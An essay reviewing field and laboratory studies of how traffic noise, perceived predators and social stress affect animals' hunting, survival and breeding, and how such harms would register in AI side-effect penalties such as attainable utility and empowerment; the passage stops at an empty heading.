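### Bats and owls in traffic noise

Siemers and Schaub (2010), in *Hunting at the highway*, tested eight greater mouse-eared bats, a European species that finds large beetles by their footsteps. They set out 64 platforms in a dark flight room and hid a loudspeaker in each. On each trial, one loudspeaker played the sound of a beetle walking on moist leaf litter, and a bat that landed on that platform within a minute could take a mealworm. Other loudspeakers filled the whole area with noise, so the bats couldn't avoid it. In the main experiment,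 the noise matched the loudest half-second of a vehicle passing 7.5, 15, 25, 35 or 50 metres away and lasted the whole trial. This experiment and a second one with recorded traffic had 5,069 trials in total.

In silence, the bats found the beetle on nearly every trial, in 5.2 seconds on average. At a simulated 7.5 metres from the highway, they succeeded on 54.6% of trials, and their successful searches took 24.6 seconds. Even at 50 metres, searches took 50% longer than in silence. Siemers and Schaub estimate that the effect extends to about 60 metres from the road.

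This loss would show up clearly in a reward function that gives a point for each beetle. If failed searches used up their full minute, a bat at 7.5 metres would find a beetle about once every 75 seconds of searching instead of once every 5. An hour's hunting would yield about a fourteenth as much food, if nothing else limited its catch.

Siemers and Schaub expect a large effect in the wild too. They assume that a bat whose search takes five times as long can detect a beetle only a fifth as far away, and conclude that it surveys only a twenty-fifth as much ground. That figure is right for the circle around the bat at any one moment, but they also say that these bats usually hunt in straight flight. A bat flying straight searches a strip, which would shrink to a fifth of its width, so the bat would search a fifth as much ground. The continuous noise also represents a vehicle that never finishes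 passing. A real recording from 15 metres, with 29 vehicles a minute and quieter moments in between, slowed the bats less than the continuous noise did.

*Traffic noise reduces foraging efficiency in wild owls* (Senzaki, Yamaura and colleagues, 2016) reports a field experiment at 103 sites in northern Japan, in farmland and grassland where many owls spend the winter. Each site had two playback points 50 metres apart. The first played traffic noise at 40, 50, 60, 70 or 80 decibels, or a silent recording. The second played a loud artificial rustle for a minute to attract owls. When that rustle stopped, a quieter one began at the first point, and observers with a night scope recorded whether the owl came within ten metres of that point.

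The 367 playbacks attracted 92 owls. Senzaki and colleagues analysed 78 of them, all short-eared or long-eared owls. The louder the traffic, the fewer owls responded to the second rustle. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional 10 decibels halved the odds of a response. Even at 40 decibels, the level they estimate for 120 metres from a road, the owls' detection of the rustle was about 17% lower than in ordinary background sound.

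The experiment shows that traffic noise alters the behaviour of wild owls but leaves the cause uncertain. The researchers counted an owl as having detected the rustle only if it approached, and the traffic noise came from the same place. An owl that heard the rustle but stayed away because of the traffic noise would have looked the same as one that heard nothing. Senzaki and colleagues accept that masking, distraction and avoidance could all have contributed. They did not measure how much the owls caught. Their artificial rustle was louder than natural prey, so the effect on real hunting could extend further than 120 metres.

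*Experimental Exposure to Noise Affects Hunting Behavior Already From a Young Age* reports that noise made young owls less likely to detect prey, and slower when they did. The owls improved with age, but noise still impaired them at 90 days old. A planner that estimated the harm of noise using only data on adult owls would leave out young owls, which were already the least efficient at finding prey.

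### Noise that leaves the prey's sound clear

To separate masking from distraction, Allen, Hristov and colleagues (*Noise distracts foraging bats*, 2021) used noise that did not overlap the sound of the prey. They tested pallid bats from Idaho, which also listen for footsteps. They set 21 loudspeakers into a board, 30 centimetres apart, and one played a cricket's footsteps, filtered to a band of 4 to 14 kHz. The bats hunted in quiet, in noise in the same band, or in equally loud noise from 14 to 24 kHz. The higher band lay above the cricket's sound and below the bats' sonar, which begins at about 30 kHz.

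Overlapping and non-overlapping noise impaired the bats about equally, although only the overlapping noise should have done so if masking were the problem. The bats landed on the right loudspeaker in 94% of their attempts in quiet, 38% in overlapping noise and 33% in non-overlapping noise. They took about 4 seconds to choose a loudspeaker in quiet and about 15 in either noise. They also made sonar calls about 25% more often in both kinds of noise, as if the task had become harder, but this did not restore their accuracy.

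We can turn these success rates into bits. With 21 equally likely loudspeakers, a bat that never made a mistake would show by its landing exactly where the prey was, which is worth log₂ 21 = 4.39 bits. If a bat is right with probability p and its mistakes fall evenly on the other 20 loudspeakers, its choice carries

I = log₂ 21 − H(p) − (1 − p) log₂ 20

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the bat will be right. This comes to about 3.8 bits in quiet, 0.75 in overlapping noise and 0.58 in non-overlapping noise.

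These bits measure how much the prey's position informs the bat's choice, whereas empowerment measures how much the bat's choice can affect what it senses next. In a very small empowerment calculation, the bat has two actions, landing on its best guess or staying in the air, and its sensor reads only whether it has food. Every correct landing is assumed to earn a mealworm. The last column of the table gives the capacity of this channel from action to sensor.

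| Sound in the room | Landings on the right loudspeaker | Information about the prey's position | Empowerment over getting food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 94% | 3.8 bits | 0.84 bits |
| Noise overlapping the prey's sound | 38% | 0.75 bits | 0.23 bits |
| Noise above the prey's sound | 33% | 0.58 bits | 0.20 bits |

The difference between quiet and noise is large, but the difference between the two kinds of noise could easily be chance, since the ranges of uncertainty around 38% and 33% mostly overlap. The assumption about mistakes also matters, because the landing would have carried about 2.4 bits instead of 0.75 if every mistake in overlapping noise had fallen on a loudspeaker directly beside the right one. The percentages count only trials on which the bat landed, which was every trial in quiet but only 79% in either kind of noise. If landing did not depend on where the prey was, the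 figures per trial fall to 0.60 bits in overlapping noise and 0.46 in non-overlapping noise.

A model whose sensor is the bat's ear would wrongly predict that the bat hunts as well in non-overlapping noise as in quiet, because the signal-to-noise ratio between 4 and 14 kHz is the same in both. An AI using that model might shift the whine of a pumping station from 10 to 20 kHz and calculate that it had removed the harm. Allen and colleagues conclude that people who manage noise should reduce it instead, because changing its frequencies is unlikely to help.

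A model would register the loss if its sensor were defined as what the bat perceives. This definition puts the bat's attention in the channel, outside the part of the bat that chooses. The modeller makes the same kind of decision when placing a deer's fear. But a modeller could not derive this sensor from the anatomy of the ear. They would need an experiment like this one for each species, or a good reason to think that another species responds in the same way.

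Such evidence is scarce for most animals. Terray, Petiteau and colleagues (2025), in *What is the evidence for the impacts of airborne anthropogenic noise*, collected 863 articles on how noise from human activity affects land and semi-aquatic animals. Of this work, 64% was on birds and 22% on mammals, with little on reptiles or arachnids. They also describe an effect they call "misleading", in which an animal mistakes noise for a natural cue and responds to it. A model that treats noise only as covering other sounds would also leave out this effect.

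### Masking or distraction?

Siemers and Schaub thought masking, rather than distraction, was the main problem for their bats. The bats never inspected the loudspeakers that produced the noise, and they searched above the platforms as they did in silence. The bats also did better when the recorded traffic had gaps between vehicles. An ear can recover from masking within milliseconds, whereas attention would probably take longer to return to the hunt.

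Allen and colleagues reply that louder noise can also be more distracting, as an experiment on hermit crabs found, so a loss that grows with loudness fits distraction as well as masking. Their reply may apply to the gaps too, because a recording with gaps contains less noise overall. They accept that the two species might differ, or that the highway noise may have been loud enough to mask the prey's sounds. An earlier study of pallid bats found about the same loss whatever the type or loudness of the noise. This is hard to reconcile with masking, which should worsen as the signal-to-noise ratio falls.

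The case for distraction also has weak points. Only three bats took part. Nobody has measured how finely a pallid bat's ear separates frequencies, so the higher-frequency noise might have masked the prey's sound a little. Allen and colleagues think this is unlikely, because another bat species' ear separates frequencies finely enough to prevent this, and because in mammals noise tends to mask sounds above its own frequency rather than below it. Stress might also have affected the bats' hunting, though Allen and colleagues doubt it was the main cause.

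*Experimental noise and light pollution alter prey detection in a nocturnal bird* reports that artificial light and noise each impaired owls' detection of prey, and that both impaired detection by sound more than detection by sight. Since light cannot mask a sound, this supports the view that interference can occur outside the ear. A model that treated hearing and sight as separate channels, with light affecting only sight, would miss part of the loss. Adding the harms from light and noise together would also be wrong, because light partly offset the effect of noise on the owls' detection of sounds.

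### What the animal knows and what the planner knows

A good model of the ear won't help if the rest of the calculation assumes that the animal already knows where its prey is. Turner and colleagues define the attainable-utility penalty on a Markov decision process, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restates it on the same kind of model. Models of this kind assume that the agent knows the current state of the world at every step, so both papers calculate Q-values for such an agent.

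A designer who put a bat's Q-values into the penalty formula would be assuming that the bat knows where every beetle is. Suppose the only reward function gives 1 for landing on the right loudspeaker in Allen and colleagues' experiment, and the bat has one attempt. A bat that knows which loudspeaker is right can get 1 with or without the noise, so the penalty for switching on the noise is zero. If the designer instead uses the real bats' success rate when they landed, the value falls from 0.94 in quiet to 0.38 in overlapping noise. The penalty is then 0.56, or 0.60 after dividing by the value of doing nothing.

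Turner and colleagues consider worlds that an agent can only partly observe, and speculate that a few auxiliary reward functions related to the AI's task would make it cautious there too. But this concerns gaps in what the AI can observe. An AI that could locate every beetle perfectly would still need to model a bat's inability to locate them.

Empowerment has a similar problem. The usual formula starts from a state s, so it assumes that an animal can fit its actions to the true state of the world. Suppose a beetle is under one of two heaps of leaves, the bat has time to search only one, and its sensor records whether it has caught anything. The formula gives the bat 1 bit however well it can hear the rustle, because a bat that knew the true state could choose whether to catch the beetle. If noise covers the rustle and the bat has no idea which heap to search, its real control is zero, since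 either choice succeeds half the time. If it can still tell the right heap four times out of five, its real control is 0.28 bits.

Salge and colleagues describe context-dependent empowerment, a version that avoids this. It groups the states that an agent cannot tell apart and calculates the channel for each group. The average empowerment across these groups is at least that of an agent that knows nothing about its state, and at most the average for an agent that knows its exact state. To count masking, a modeller has to use this version whenever the noise hides something the animal needs to know before it acts. The usual formula is enough when the noise hides the result of an action, such as a chick's answer to its mother's call.

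*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) makes the corresponding change for reward. It extends the method of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, which rewards an AI partly according to how well others can do afterwards. The original method assumed that those others could observe everything. The extension describes each of them with a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent's observations may not reveal the state. It replaces the value V(s) with V(h, s), where h is the history of what the other agent has observed and done. The value depends on both because the agent's behaviour depends on its history, while the world's response depends on the state.

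They tested this in a simulated kitchen with a wet floor and a warning sign. The robot's shortest route knocks the sign over. A person who comes in later cannot see that the floor is wet, slips, and loses 10 points. A robot that assumed the person could observe everything knocked the sign over, because such a person would not need it. The robot that modelled the person's limited view went round the sign and lost 2 points by doing so. Knocking over the sign resembles masking a rustle, because both remove information about a danger and leave the danger in place.

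In another test, the robot that assumed full observation moved some cooking utensils to a cupboard where they were quicker to reach. The person looked in the old cupboard first and lost a point. An AI could make the same mistake by moving a hedgehog's food bowl closer to its nest without leaving any scent for the hedgehog to follow.

The method can also register distraction, because V(h, s) depends on what the other agent would actually do. A designer could give the model bat the error rates of real bats in noise. Attainable utility calculated from limited observations would miss distraction if those observations included only what reaches the ear, because it assumes that the bat makes the best possible use of what it hears. A perfectly attentive bat could still find the cricket in non-overlapping noise. Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human policies by hand, but for an animal,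 someone would have to find out what it does when it hears nothing useful, such as whether it keeps searching, guesses or moves to another wood.

This method also counts lost information only when it lowers the reward the other agent can expect. If the reward function covered survival, noise that stopped voles from hearing owls would count to the extent that owls then caught more of them. The voles' uncertainty would not count in itself, however unpleasant it might be.

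### Lost prey without distress, and distress without lost prey

None of the hunting experiments measured how the animals felt. Siemers and Schaub's bats showed the same type of search flight in noise as in silence, and all but one flew on every trial. This suggests that the noise did not greatly distress them, but the evidence is weak. The researchers tested each bat only while it was clearly motivated to hunt. The bat that missed trials flew on just 13 of its 64 at the simulated 7.5 metres, and in an earlier experiment bats of this species avoided loud noise when they had the choice.

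Allen and colleagues' bats show more directly that reluctance to hunt can change while hunting ability does not. At first the bats often refused to hunt in noise. Over ten nights they became more willing, but no more accurate. If their early reluctance was a sign of discomfort, the discomfort faded while the loss of information remained. A penalty based on hunting success would have stayed the same throughout. The three bats may also have been unusually tolerant, since Allen and colleagues had excluded another bat that would not fly in the noise at all. The researchers suggest measuring heart rates to learn how bats respond physically while hunting.

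In the wild, poor hunting could make a bat suffer from hunger even if the noise itself did not bother it. The bats in these experiments still had regular meals, so we can learn little from them about how hungry a wild bat would become. A bat with a quieter wood nearby might lose only some flying time, while one with nowhere else to hunt could starve, even though both would lose the same number of bits on each attempt.

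Noise can also distress an animal that is not listening for anything. *The combined effects of elevated predation risk and anthropogenic noise*, a study of dwarf mongooses, lists stress and perceived threat as effects of noise alongside masking and distraction. Animals that perceive noise as a threat may watch their surroundings more and feed less, much as they do when a predator is near. An empowerment calculation based on masking alone would show no loss if the noise covered no sound the animal needed.

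*Ecological Exposure History Shapes Giraffe Vigilance Responses to Anthropogenic Noise* describes a playback experiment on wild giraffes at several sites. Giraffes from sites with little disturbance became the most watchful when they heard machines and people. Their watchfulness doesn't prove fear, and the noise could have hidden an approaching lion. But giraffes don't use hearing to find leaves, and the same noise should mask the same sounds at quiet and busy sites. A model of masking would therefore assign the same loss to giraffes at both, although those at quiet sites reacted much more strongly. If the reaction lasted long enough to affect a giraffe's health or breeding, empowerment and attainable-utility penalties might still register it through those effects.

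## Whether chronic stress shortens life and reduces breeding

A giraffe that stays on guard for months may fall ill more easily or raise fewer young, and a model could detect such losses from biologists' counts of deaths and births. These counts would reveal long-lasting distress only to the extent that it reliably changes survival and breeding. Much of the research on this link uses stress hormones, which are far easier to measure than distress but only loosely related to it.

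### How the stress response works

When an animal's brain detects a threat, nerves running to the adrenal glands, near the kidneys, make them release adrenaline within seconds. The heart beats faster and more blood goes to the muscles. A slower response starts at the same time:

1. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, releases a hormone that travels to the pituitary gland just below it.
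2. The pituitary releases another hormone into the bloodstream.
3. When that hormone reaches the adrenal glands, they release glucocorticoids over the next few minutes. The main glucocorticoid is cortisol in baboons and people, and corticosterone in mice, birds and frogs.
4. Glucocorticoids move stored energy into the blood and slow down processes that can wait, such as growth and breeding.
5. They also act on the brain and pituitary to reduce the first two hormones, so the whole response fades once the threat has passed.

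Biologists call this chain the hypothalamic-pituitary-adrenal (HPA) axis. In the short term, it keeps animals alive. Campos, Archie and colleagues (2021) point out in *Glucocorticoid exposure predicts survival in female baboons* that critically ill patients who cannot produce enough glucocorticoids are less likely to survive.

The same effects become harmful when they continue for weeks or months. Glucocorticoids restrain inflammation, which stops the immune system from damaging healthy tissue, but after months of this the body fights infections and closes wounds more slowly. The hormones raise blood sugar partly by breaking down protein that the body could have used for repairs. They also weaken the signals from the brain to the ovaries and testes, so an animal may ovulate less often or produce less sperm. Campos and colleagues list heart disease, diabetes and poor immune function among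 the known effects of chronically high levels, but they note that before their work, almost no evidence linked such levels to shorter lives in wild animals.

### Why the hormones are a poor guide to feelings

Glucocorticoids rise whenever the body needs more energy, whether or not the animal is distressed. In the baboons that Campos and colleagues studied, levels varied with age, pregnancy, social rank, rainfall, temperature and group size. *Relevance of state–behaviour feedbacks for animal welfare* describes feelings by their valence and arousal, where arousal is how activated the animal is. An excited animal and a terrified one are both highly aroused, and glucocorticoids can rise in either. Distress can also differ when hormone levels are the same, as it probably did between the rats that could end their electric shocks and those that could not.

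Noise can either raise or lower corticosterone. Traffic noise raised it in female frogs, according to *Traffic noise causes physiological stress and impairs breeding migration behaviour in frogs*. Blickley, Word and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental Chronic Noise Is Related to Elevated Fecal Corticosteroid Metabolites*, played industrial noise to male sage-grouse and found more of the hormone's breakdown products in their droppings. But *Traffic noise exposure depresses plasma corticosterone and delays offspring growth* reports that the same zebra finches had less corticosterone when they bred in traffic noise than when they bred in quiet, and that their nestlings were lighter in the noise. A planner that treated corticosterone as a measure of distress would conclude that the noise had made the finches less distressed.

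Some researchers attribute such falls to long-term stress, since an HPA axis that has been active for too long may begin to produce less hormone than normal. They may be right, but if both a rise and a fall can indicate stress, a hormone level cannot show whether an animal is stressed unless we know which to expect. Broad comparisons have not settled the matter. Injaian, Francis and colleagues (2020), in *Baseline and stress-induced corticosterone levels across birds and reptiles*, found that levels did not vary with how urban the animals' surroundings were, and *Birds living near airports do not show consistently higher levels* reports a similar lack of pattern for corticosterone in feathers.

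### Stress hormones and survival in wild baboons

Campos and colleagues analysed 14,173 droppings from 242 adult female baboons in the Amboseli ecosystem in Kenya. The samples covered 1,634 years of baboon life, with a median of seven per female per year, whereas earlier studies of wild animals had usually measured each animal's hormones only once or twice. The researchers estimated how each female's glucocorticoid levels changed over her adult life, after adjusting for known influences such as rank and rainfall, and how those levels were related to her risk of death.

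Females with higher glucocorticoid levels died sooner. In the model that used current levels, a female with twice the level of another had about twice the risk of dying at any given time, although the data are compatible with anything from 1.1 to 3.9 times. In the model that used accumulated exposure, the researchers compared two simulated baboons alive at 14, one that had always been at the 90th percentile for her age and one that had always been at the 10th. The first had an even chance of reaching 19.6 years and the second of reaching 25.0, a difference of 5.4 years, or roughly a quarter of an adult female's life expectancy. They say the effect is about as large as that of social isolation or several kinds of hardship in early life.

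The study was observational, so the hormones may not have caused the deaths. A baboon with a long-standing illness, for example, might have high glucocorticoids because she is ill and die early for the same reason. The high levels might even have prolonged her life. Campos and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out such explanations. They found no sign that hormones surged shortly before death, but the estimate was so uncertain that they could have missed a substantial surge. They also did not measure how the baboons felt. A planner therefore cannot use the 5.4-year figure to estimate how much life a baboon loses by being miserable.

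Similar evidence comes from other wild primates. Rakotoniaina, Kappeler and colleagues (2017), in *Hair cortisol concentrations correlate negatively with survival in a wild primate population*, found that grey mouse lemurs with more cortisol in their hair were less likely to survive. *Stress responsiveness in a wild primate predicts survival* compares 14 female capuchin monkeys that died during an extreme drought with 14 survivors from the same social groups, and reports that a female's stress responsiveness predicted whether she survived. This suggests that average hormone level may not be the only thing that affects survival.

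### Bullied mice

In experiments on captive animals, researchers can choose the stressor. Razzoli, Nyuyki‐Dufe and colleagues (2018), in *Social stress shortens lifespan in mice*, placed 172 male mice in the home cages of unfamiliar males. They tossed a coin to decide whether each mouse would live with a male from an aggressive strain or a milder one. For four weeks the two could fight for up to ten minutes a day. A perforated partition then separated them for the rest of their lives, but they could still see, hear and smell each other.

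Mice that became clearly subordinate had a median lifespan 12.4% shorter than mice that became clearly dominant, and their death rate was 1.75 times as high. Subordinates still had more corticosterone breakdown products in their droppings two months after the fights ended. In a separate group that the researchers killed at 17 months, half of the subordinate mice they examined had early damage to the arteries near the heart, and none of the dominant mice did. The mice were able to fight for less than five hours in total, so the constant presence of the other male may have caused much of the harm.

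Razzoli and colleagues describe the effect on lifespan as causal, but they randomized only which strain a mouse lived with, and strain made no difference to survival. Rank did, but it depended partly on the mouse, and a frail mouse might be more likely both to lose fights and to die early. *Innate sensitivity to stress facilitates inflammation, alters metabolism and shortens lifespan* shows that this is plausible. Mice bred to be submissive died sooner than mice bred to be dominant, although nobody deliberately stressed either group. But submissive mice may find an ordinary cage stressful, so this result doesn't rule out stress as the cause.

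The lack of a difference between strains is also weaker evidence against a causal effect than it appears. Of the 86 mice placed with an aggressive male, 53 became clearly subordinate, compared with 8 of the 86 placed with a milder one. If being subordinate raised the death rate by 75%, and mice with no clear rank died at the same rate as dominant ones, the death rate should have been about a third higher among the mice placed with aggressive males. By a rough calculation, an experiment with 172 mice would miss a difference of this size about half the time. Social stress probably does shorten the lives of some male mice, but the 12.4% figure could partly reflect other differences between winners and losers. Subordinate mice also ate more for the rest of their lives, which may account for part of the loss.

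A mouse's lifespan seemed to depend on how it responded as well as on how often the other male attacked it. Mice that were attacked often and rarely fought back had the shortest lives, while those that were attacked often but fought back lived about as long as mice in peaceful pairs. This resembles the protective effect of control in the shock experiments, but only 14 mice were in the group that fought back. Razzoli and colleagues tested only males, because female laboratory mice are less territorial and generally more resilient to this kind of stress.

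The duration of the stress matters too. *The mouse Social Frailty Index (mSFI)* scores how well ageing mice function socially. Four weeks of subordination did not affect the score, but nine mice subordinated for life scored worse than other mice at 10, 16 and 21 months. The comparison mice came from a separate experiment, so differences in treatment could have contributed to the gap.

### Can early death reveal past suffering?

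In *Negative affective states and their effects on morbidity, mortality and longevity*, a review first published in 2012, Walker, Duggan and colleagues (2023) argue that negative feelings shorten animals' lives through the stress response. Chronic stressors such as social isolation make animals feel bad and keep the HPA axis and the adrenaline response active, which damages the body and worsens conditions such as heart disease and cancer. They propose that death rates could therefore help researchers assess how animals have felt in the past, especially pets and zoo animals, which often live out their natural lifespans.

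Walker and colleagues also say that death rates are an insensitive measure and depend on many things besides feelings. They may still be useful to an inspector comparing zoos, who can look for other signs as well. But an AI with no other information about feelings would miss the many unhappy animals that die at a normal age.

Researchers can ask people directly about their feelings, but even in people the link between stress and earlier death is uncertain. *The interaction between stress and positive affect in predicting mortality* reports that people who felt more stressed had a higher risk of death when the researchers adjusted only for age and sex. The link was no longer statistically significant after they also adjusted for depressive symptoms, chronic disease, health behaviour and demographic differences. But depressive symptoms are partly bad feelings, and stress might lead people to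 drink or sleep badly, so adjusting for these could remove some of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

Pleasant experiences can also shorten life. Bateson and Poirier, in *Can biomarkers of biological age be used to assess cumulative lifetime experience*, give the example of macaques rewarded with sweets, which may please the monkeys now but cause obesity and tooth decay later.

### Sparrows that hear predators

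The best evidence that a perceived threat alone can reduce breeding comes from song sparrows on small islands off British Columbia. In *Perceived Predation Risk Reduces the Number of Offspring Songbirds Produce per Year*, Zanette, White and colleagues (2011) protected every nest with electric fences and netting and filmed the nests to confirm that no predator got in. They played recordings every few minutes, day and night, four days on and four days off, through the 130-day breeding season. Twelve females heard predators such as hawks, owls and raccoons, and another twelve heard harmless animals such as geese and seals.

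The females that heard predators produced 40% fewer young over the season. They laid fewer eggs, a larger share of the eggs failed to hatch, and more of the nestlings died. The researchers had matched each predator's call with a similar sound from a harmless animal, such as a raven's caw with a goose's honk, so masking could hardly explain the difference, which came from what the sounds meant to the birds.

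The birds' behaviour may explain the loss. Females that heard predators nested in denser, thornier vegetation, fled sooner when a person approached and spent less time on their eggs. Parents also brought food to the nest less often, and their nestlings weighed less and cooled more when the mother left. Zanette and colleagues link the choice of nest site mainly to deaths among young nestlings, which cannot keep themselves warm, and the lack of food to later deaths.

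The researchers chose which recordings each female heard and spread the two treatments across the islands as evenly as they could. They did not measure the birds' hormones or feelings. They think the parents were probably stressed, but a calm bird that stayed away from its nest whenever it heard a hawk could lose as many young. A planner can learn from the experiment what happens to sparrows surrounded by the sounds of predators, whether or not those sparrows suffer.

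The 40% may not apply to ordinary woodland either. Song sparrows on these islands usually lose at least half their young to predators. Behind the fences, hiding the nest and visiting it less often had drawbacks but could not save any young, whereas elsewhere such caution might. *Frightened birds make bad parents*, a post on the biology blog Denim and Tweed, also suggests that many prey animals could reduce the harm by changing their behaviour in other ways. On the other hand, Zanette and colleagues expect that fear also reduces the survival of adults and of young that have left the nest, effects they did not count.

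Other birds show similar but smaller changes. *Born without a Silver Spoon*, a review of hardship in early life, describes an experiment in which great tits saw stuffed sparrowhawks or stuffed song thrushes before and during egg-laying. Mothers that saw hawks had lighter young, even though the experimenters swapped nestlings between the two groups. The young also had longer wings, which might help them escape hawks, so it isn't clear that they were worse off.

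### Eggs and nestlings in noise

Kleist, Guralnick and colleagues (2018), in *Chronic anthropogenic noise disrupts glucocorticoid signaling and has multiple effects on fitness*, tested whether noise affects breeding through stress hormones. They put up 240 nest boxes at 12 pairs of sites in the gas fields of New Mexico. One site in each pair had a large compressor that ran constantly, while the other had similar equipment and vegetation but no compressor. This was a natural experiment, since the gas companies had placed the compressors and the birds chose their own boxes. The researchers found no sign that heavier females were taking the quiet boxes.

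In all three species that Kleist and colleagues studied, females and nestlings in louder places had less corticosterone in their blood under normal conditions. After ten minutes in a cloth bag, however, nestlings from louder places had more than those from quieter places. The researchers interpret this pattern as a sign of chronic stress, partly because laboratory animals under prolonged stress have shown it too.

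The effect on breeding was less consistent. Fewer western bluebird eggs hatched in louder boxes, but there was no clear effect among mountain bluebirds or ash-throated flycatchers. The western bluebird result is also fairly weak. Kleist and colleagues report 85% confidence intervals, and by a rough calculation the more usual 95% interval would include no effect. Nestlings of all three species grew best at about 70 decibels and less well in quieter or louder places. The researchers suggest that moderate noise may keep predators away without interfering much with the parents.

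Among these birds, females with more corticosterone while incubating hatched more of their eggs, whereas baboons with more glucocorticoids died sooner. A planner that learned from the baboons that high levels are bad would make the wrong prediction for the birds. *Landscape of stress* reports that cortisol did not predict litter size in 54 wild female fishers, North American relatives of the marten.

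Where animals choose to live can be equally misleading. Western bluebirds nest as readily in noisy places as in quiet ones, so a model trained on maps of their nests would show no effect of noise. The other two species avoid noise, so part of their loss may be nests they never built, which a count of hatched eggs would miss.

Schroeder, Nakagawa and colleagues (2012), in *Passerine Birds Breeding under Chronic Noise Experience Reduced Fitness*, found stronger evidence among house sparrows on an island. Nests near large generators produced fewer young, and fewer of those young joined the breeding population. The difference remained after the researchers used nestlings raised by foster parents to control for their birth parents' genetic quality. This makes it less likely that the difference arose because the noisy area attracted poorer birds, although something else about the area could have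 affected them.

Meillère, Buchanan and colleagues (2024), in *Pre- and postnatal noise directly impairs avian development, with fitness consequences*, exposed zebra finch eggs and nestlings, but not their parents, to traffic noise. Templeton (2024) explains in *Noisy nests*, a commentary on the experiment, that the researchers moved the eggs and nestlings to another room overnight and then returned them to their parents. Some birds heard traffic as embryos, some as nestlings and some as both. Others heard finch song.

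Fewer eggs hatched if the embryos had heard traffic. The surviving young were smaller at 12 days but had caught up by 40 days. Their telomeres, the protective caps on the ends of chromosomes, were shorter and stayed shorter in adulthood. Telomeres tend to shorten with age and illness, so many biologists use them as a rough sign of ageing. But they don't always shorten when there are other signs of harm. In Razzoli and colleagues' study, subordinate mice died earlier but had telomeres of normal length.

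The largest effect came years later, when birds that had heard traffic noise early in life produced fewer young, even with mates that had not heard it. Templeton puts the average reduction at roughly 30% to 60% across several breeding attempts and attributes it mainly to fewer eggs hatching. Nobody measured whether the noise distressed the young birds, and an embryo may not feel anything for much of its development. A model trained on these results would register a large harm that might have involved little or no suffering.

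*An experimental test of chronic traffic noise exposure on parental behaviour* describes two earlier experiments in which pairs of zebra finches bred in noise. In one, more embryos died, but the pairs raised as many young as pairs in quiet, apparently because they laid more eggs. In the other, noise affected neither the number of deaths nor the number of young. The young were lighter in both. If Meillère and colleagues are right, the counts in these experiments may have ended before the main loss appeared.

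Researchers could learn more about the finches' feelings by letting them move away from the noise. *Growing up with chronic traffic noise exposure* describes highway noise at two levels, a loud one that zebra finches had avoided in earlier tests and a moderate one that they had not. The avoidance suggests that they found the loud noise unpleasant. None of the breeding experiments both tested avoidance and counted young in the same birds, so we don't know whether the birds that disliked the noise most also lost the most young.

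### Long life or many young

Survival and breeding can also change in opposite directions. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, have a single mating season, during which their glucocorticoids rise so high that their immune systems fail. They all die within weeks, but a successful male leaves many young. The season would therefore count as a disaster or a success depending on whether a model included only survival or only breeding.

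Less extreme trade-offs are common, because an animal can't use the same energy to raise young and repair its own body. Suppose one vole raises six young in each of two seasons, while another raises twelve in a single season and then dies. Both have the same number of young, but the second lives half as long. If a stressor made voles breed earlier and die younger, a count of lifetime young could show no change. The frightened sparrows made a similar change by laying fewer but heavier eggs, although they still had far fewer young.

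### What a model could learn from deaths and births

For a planner, the sparrow experiment provides the most useful figure, because the researchers controlled what the birds heard and the loss appeared within one season. A model could reasonably predict fewer young if a plan would fill a songbird's territory with predator-like sounds for months, but it could not apply the 40% figure to an afternoon of barking dogs or to a species that doesn't fear the predator in question. The evidence on noise supports a similar prediction for loud, continuous sound around nests, but doesn't give one figure for all birds. For social stress, the mouse evidence suggests that the harm to survival takes months or a lifetime to develop, and that it may depend on whether the victim can fight back or escape.

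Many weaker effects will escape notice because detecting them takes so many animals. We can estimate how many deaths researchers would need to record to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in death rates between two equal groups:

deaths needed ≈ 31.4 / (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the death rate in the stressed group divided by the rate in the comparison group. To detect a ratio of 1.75, as in the subordinate mice, researchers would need about 100 deaths. If a stressor raised the death rate by a fifth, they would need about 940, nearly four times the number of female baboons in the Amboseli study. An AI that assumed undetected effects didn't exist would therefore treat many moderate stressors as harmless.

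## How a shorter life and fewer young enter the calculation

Once biologists have shown that a stressor raises an animal's death rate, a planner can calculate how much the stressor lowers the animal's attainable utility and empowerment. For the same harm, the calculated loss can be almost nothing or nearly half of the animal's prospects, depending on the time horizon. Reduced breeding is harder to include because the designer has to decide whose options to count when an animal is never born.

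### A higher death rate in attainable utility

Take an animal that has the same chance h of dying every day, and a reward function that gives 1 for each day it is alive. The animal collects 1 today, and with probability 1 − h it is still alive tomorrow, with the same prospects as before. Its attainable utility V is therefore

V = 1 + γ(1 − h)V, which gives V = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − h))

Discounting and death enter this formula in the same way. An animal with a 0.1% daily risk of death and no discounting has a value of 1,000, and so does an immortal animal with γ = 0.999. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses the same equivalence when it interprets γ as the probability that a task continues for another step. A low γ acts like a second, much larger risk of death, so a change in the real risk barely changes the animal's value.

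Suppose a stressor doubles an animal's daily risk of death from 0.0005 to 0.001, so that its expected life falls from 2,000 days to 1,000.

| γ per day | Effective horizon | Value before | Value after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 days | 9.96 | 9.91 | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 95.3 | 91.0 | 4.5% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 days | 667 | 500 | 25% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 days | 1,667 | 909 | 45% |

If a designer put these values into Turner and colleagues' formula, with no other reward functions, the last column would be the penalty before multiplication by λ. With their default λ of 0.67, halving the animal's expected life would reduce the AI's reward by 0.003 at γ = 0.9 and by 0.30 at γ = 0.9999. In most of their grid worlds the AI received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, so at γ = 0.9 almost any convenience would outweigh the penalty for the harm.

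The length of a step matters as much as γ does. Turner and colleagues used γ = 0.996 by default. If each step is a day, the loss in this example is 10%, but if each step is an hour, it is 0.5%.

These losses assume that the stressor raises the risk from the first day onward. If it doubled the risk for only 30 days, the loss would stay below 1.5% even with no discounting. Chronic stress may also remove days mainly from the end of life, where discounting reduces their weight more. Suppose an animal would live for exactly 1,000 days and stress shortens its life by 12.4%, the figure for subordinate mice. The loss is 12% at γ = 0.9999 but only 0.01% at γ = 0.99, where nearly all of the value comes from the first few hundred days.

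### A higher death rate in empowerment

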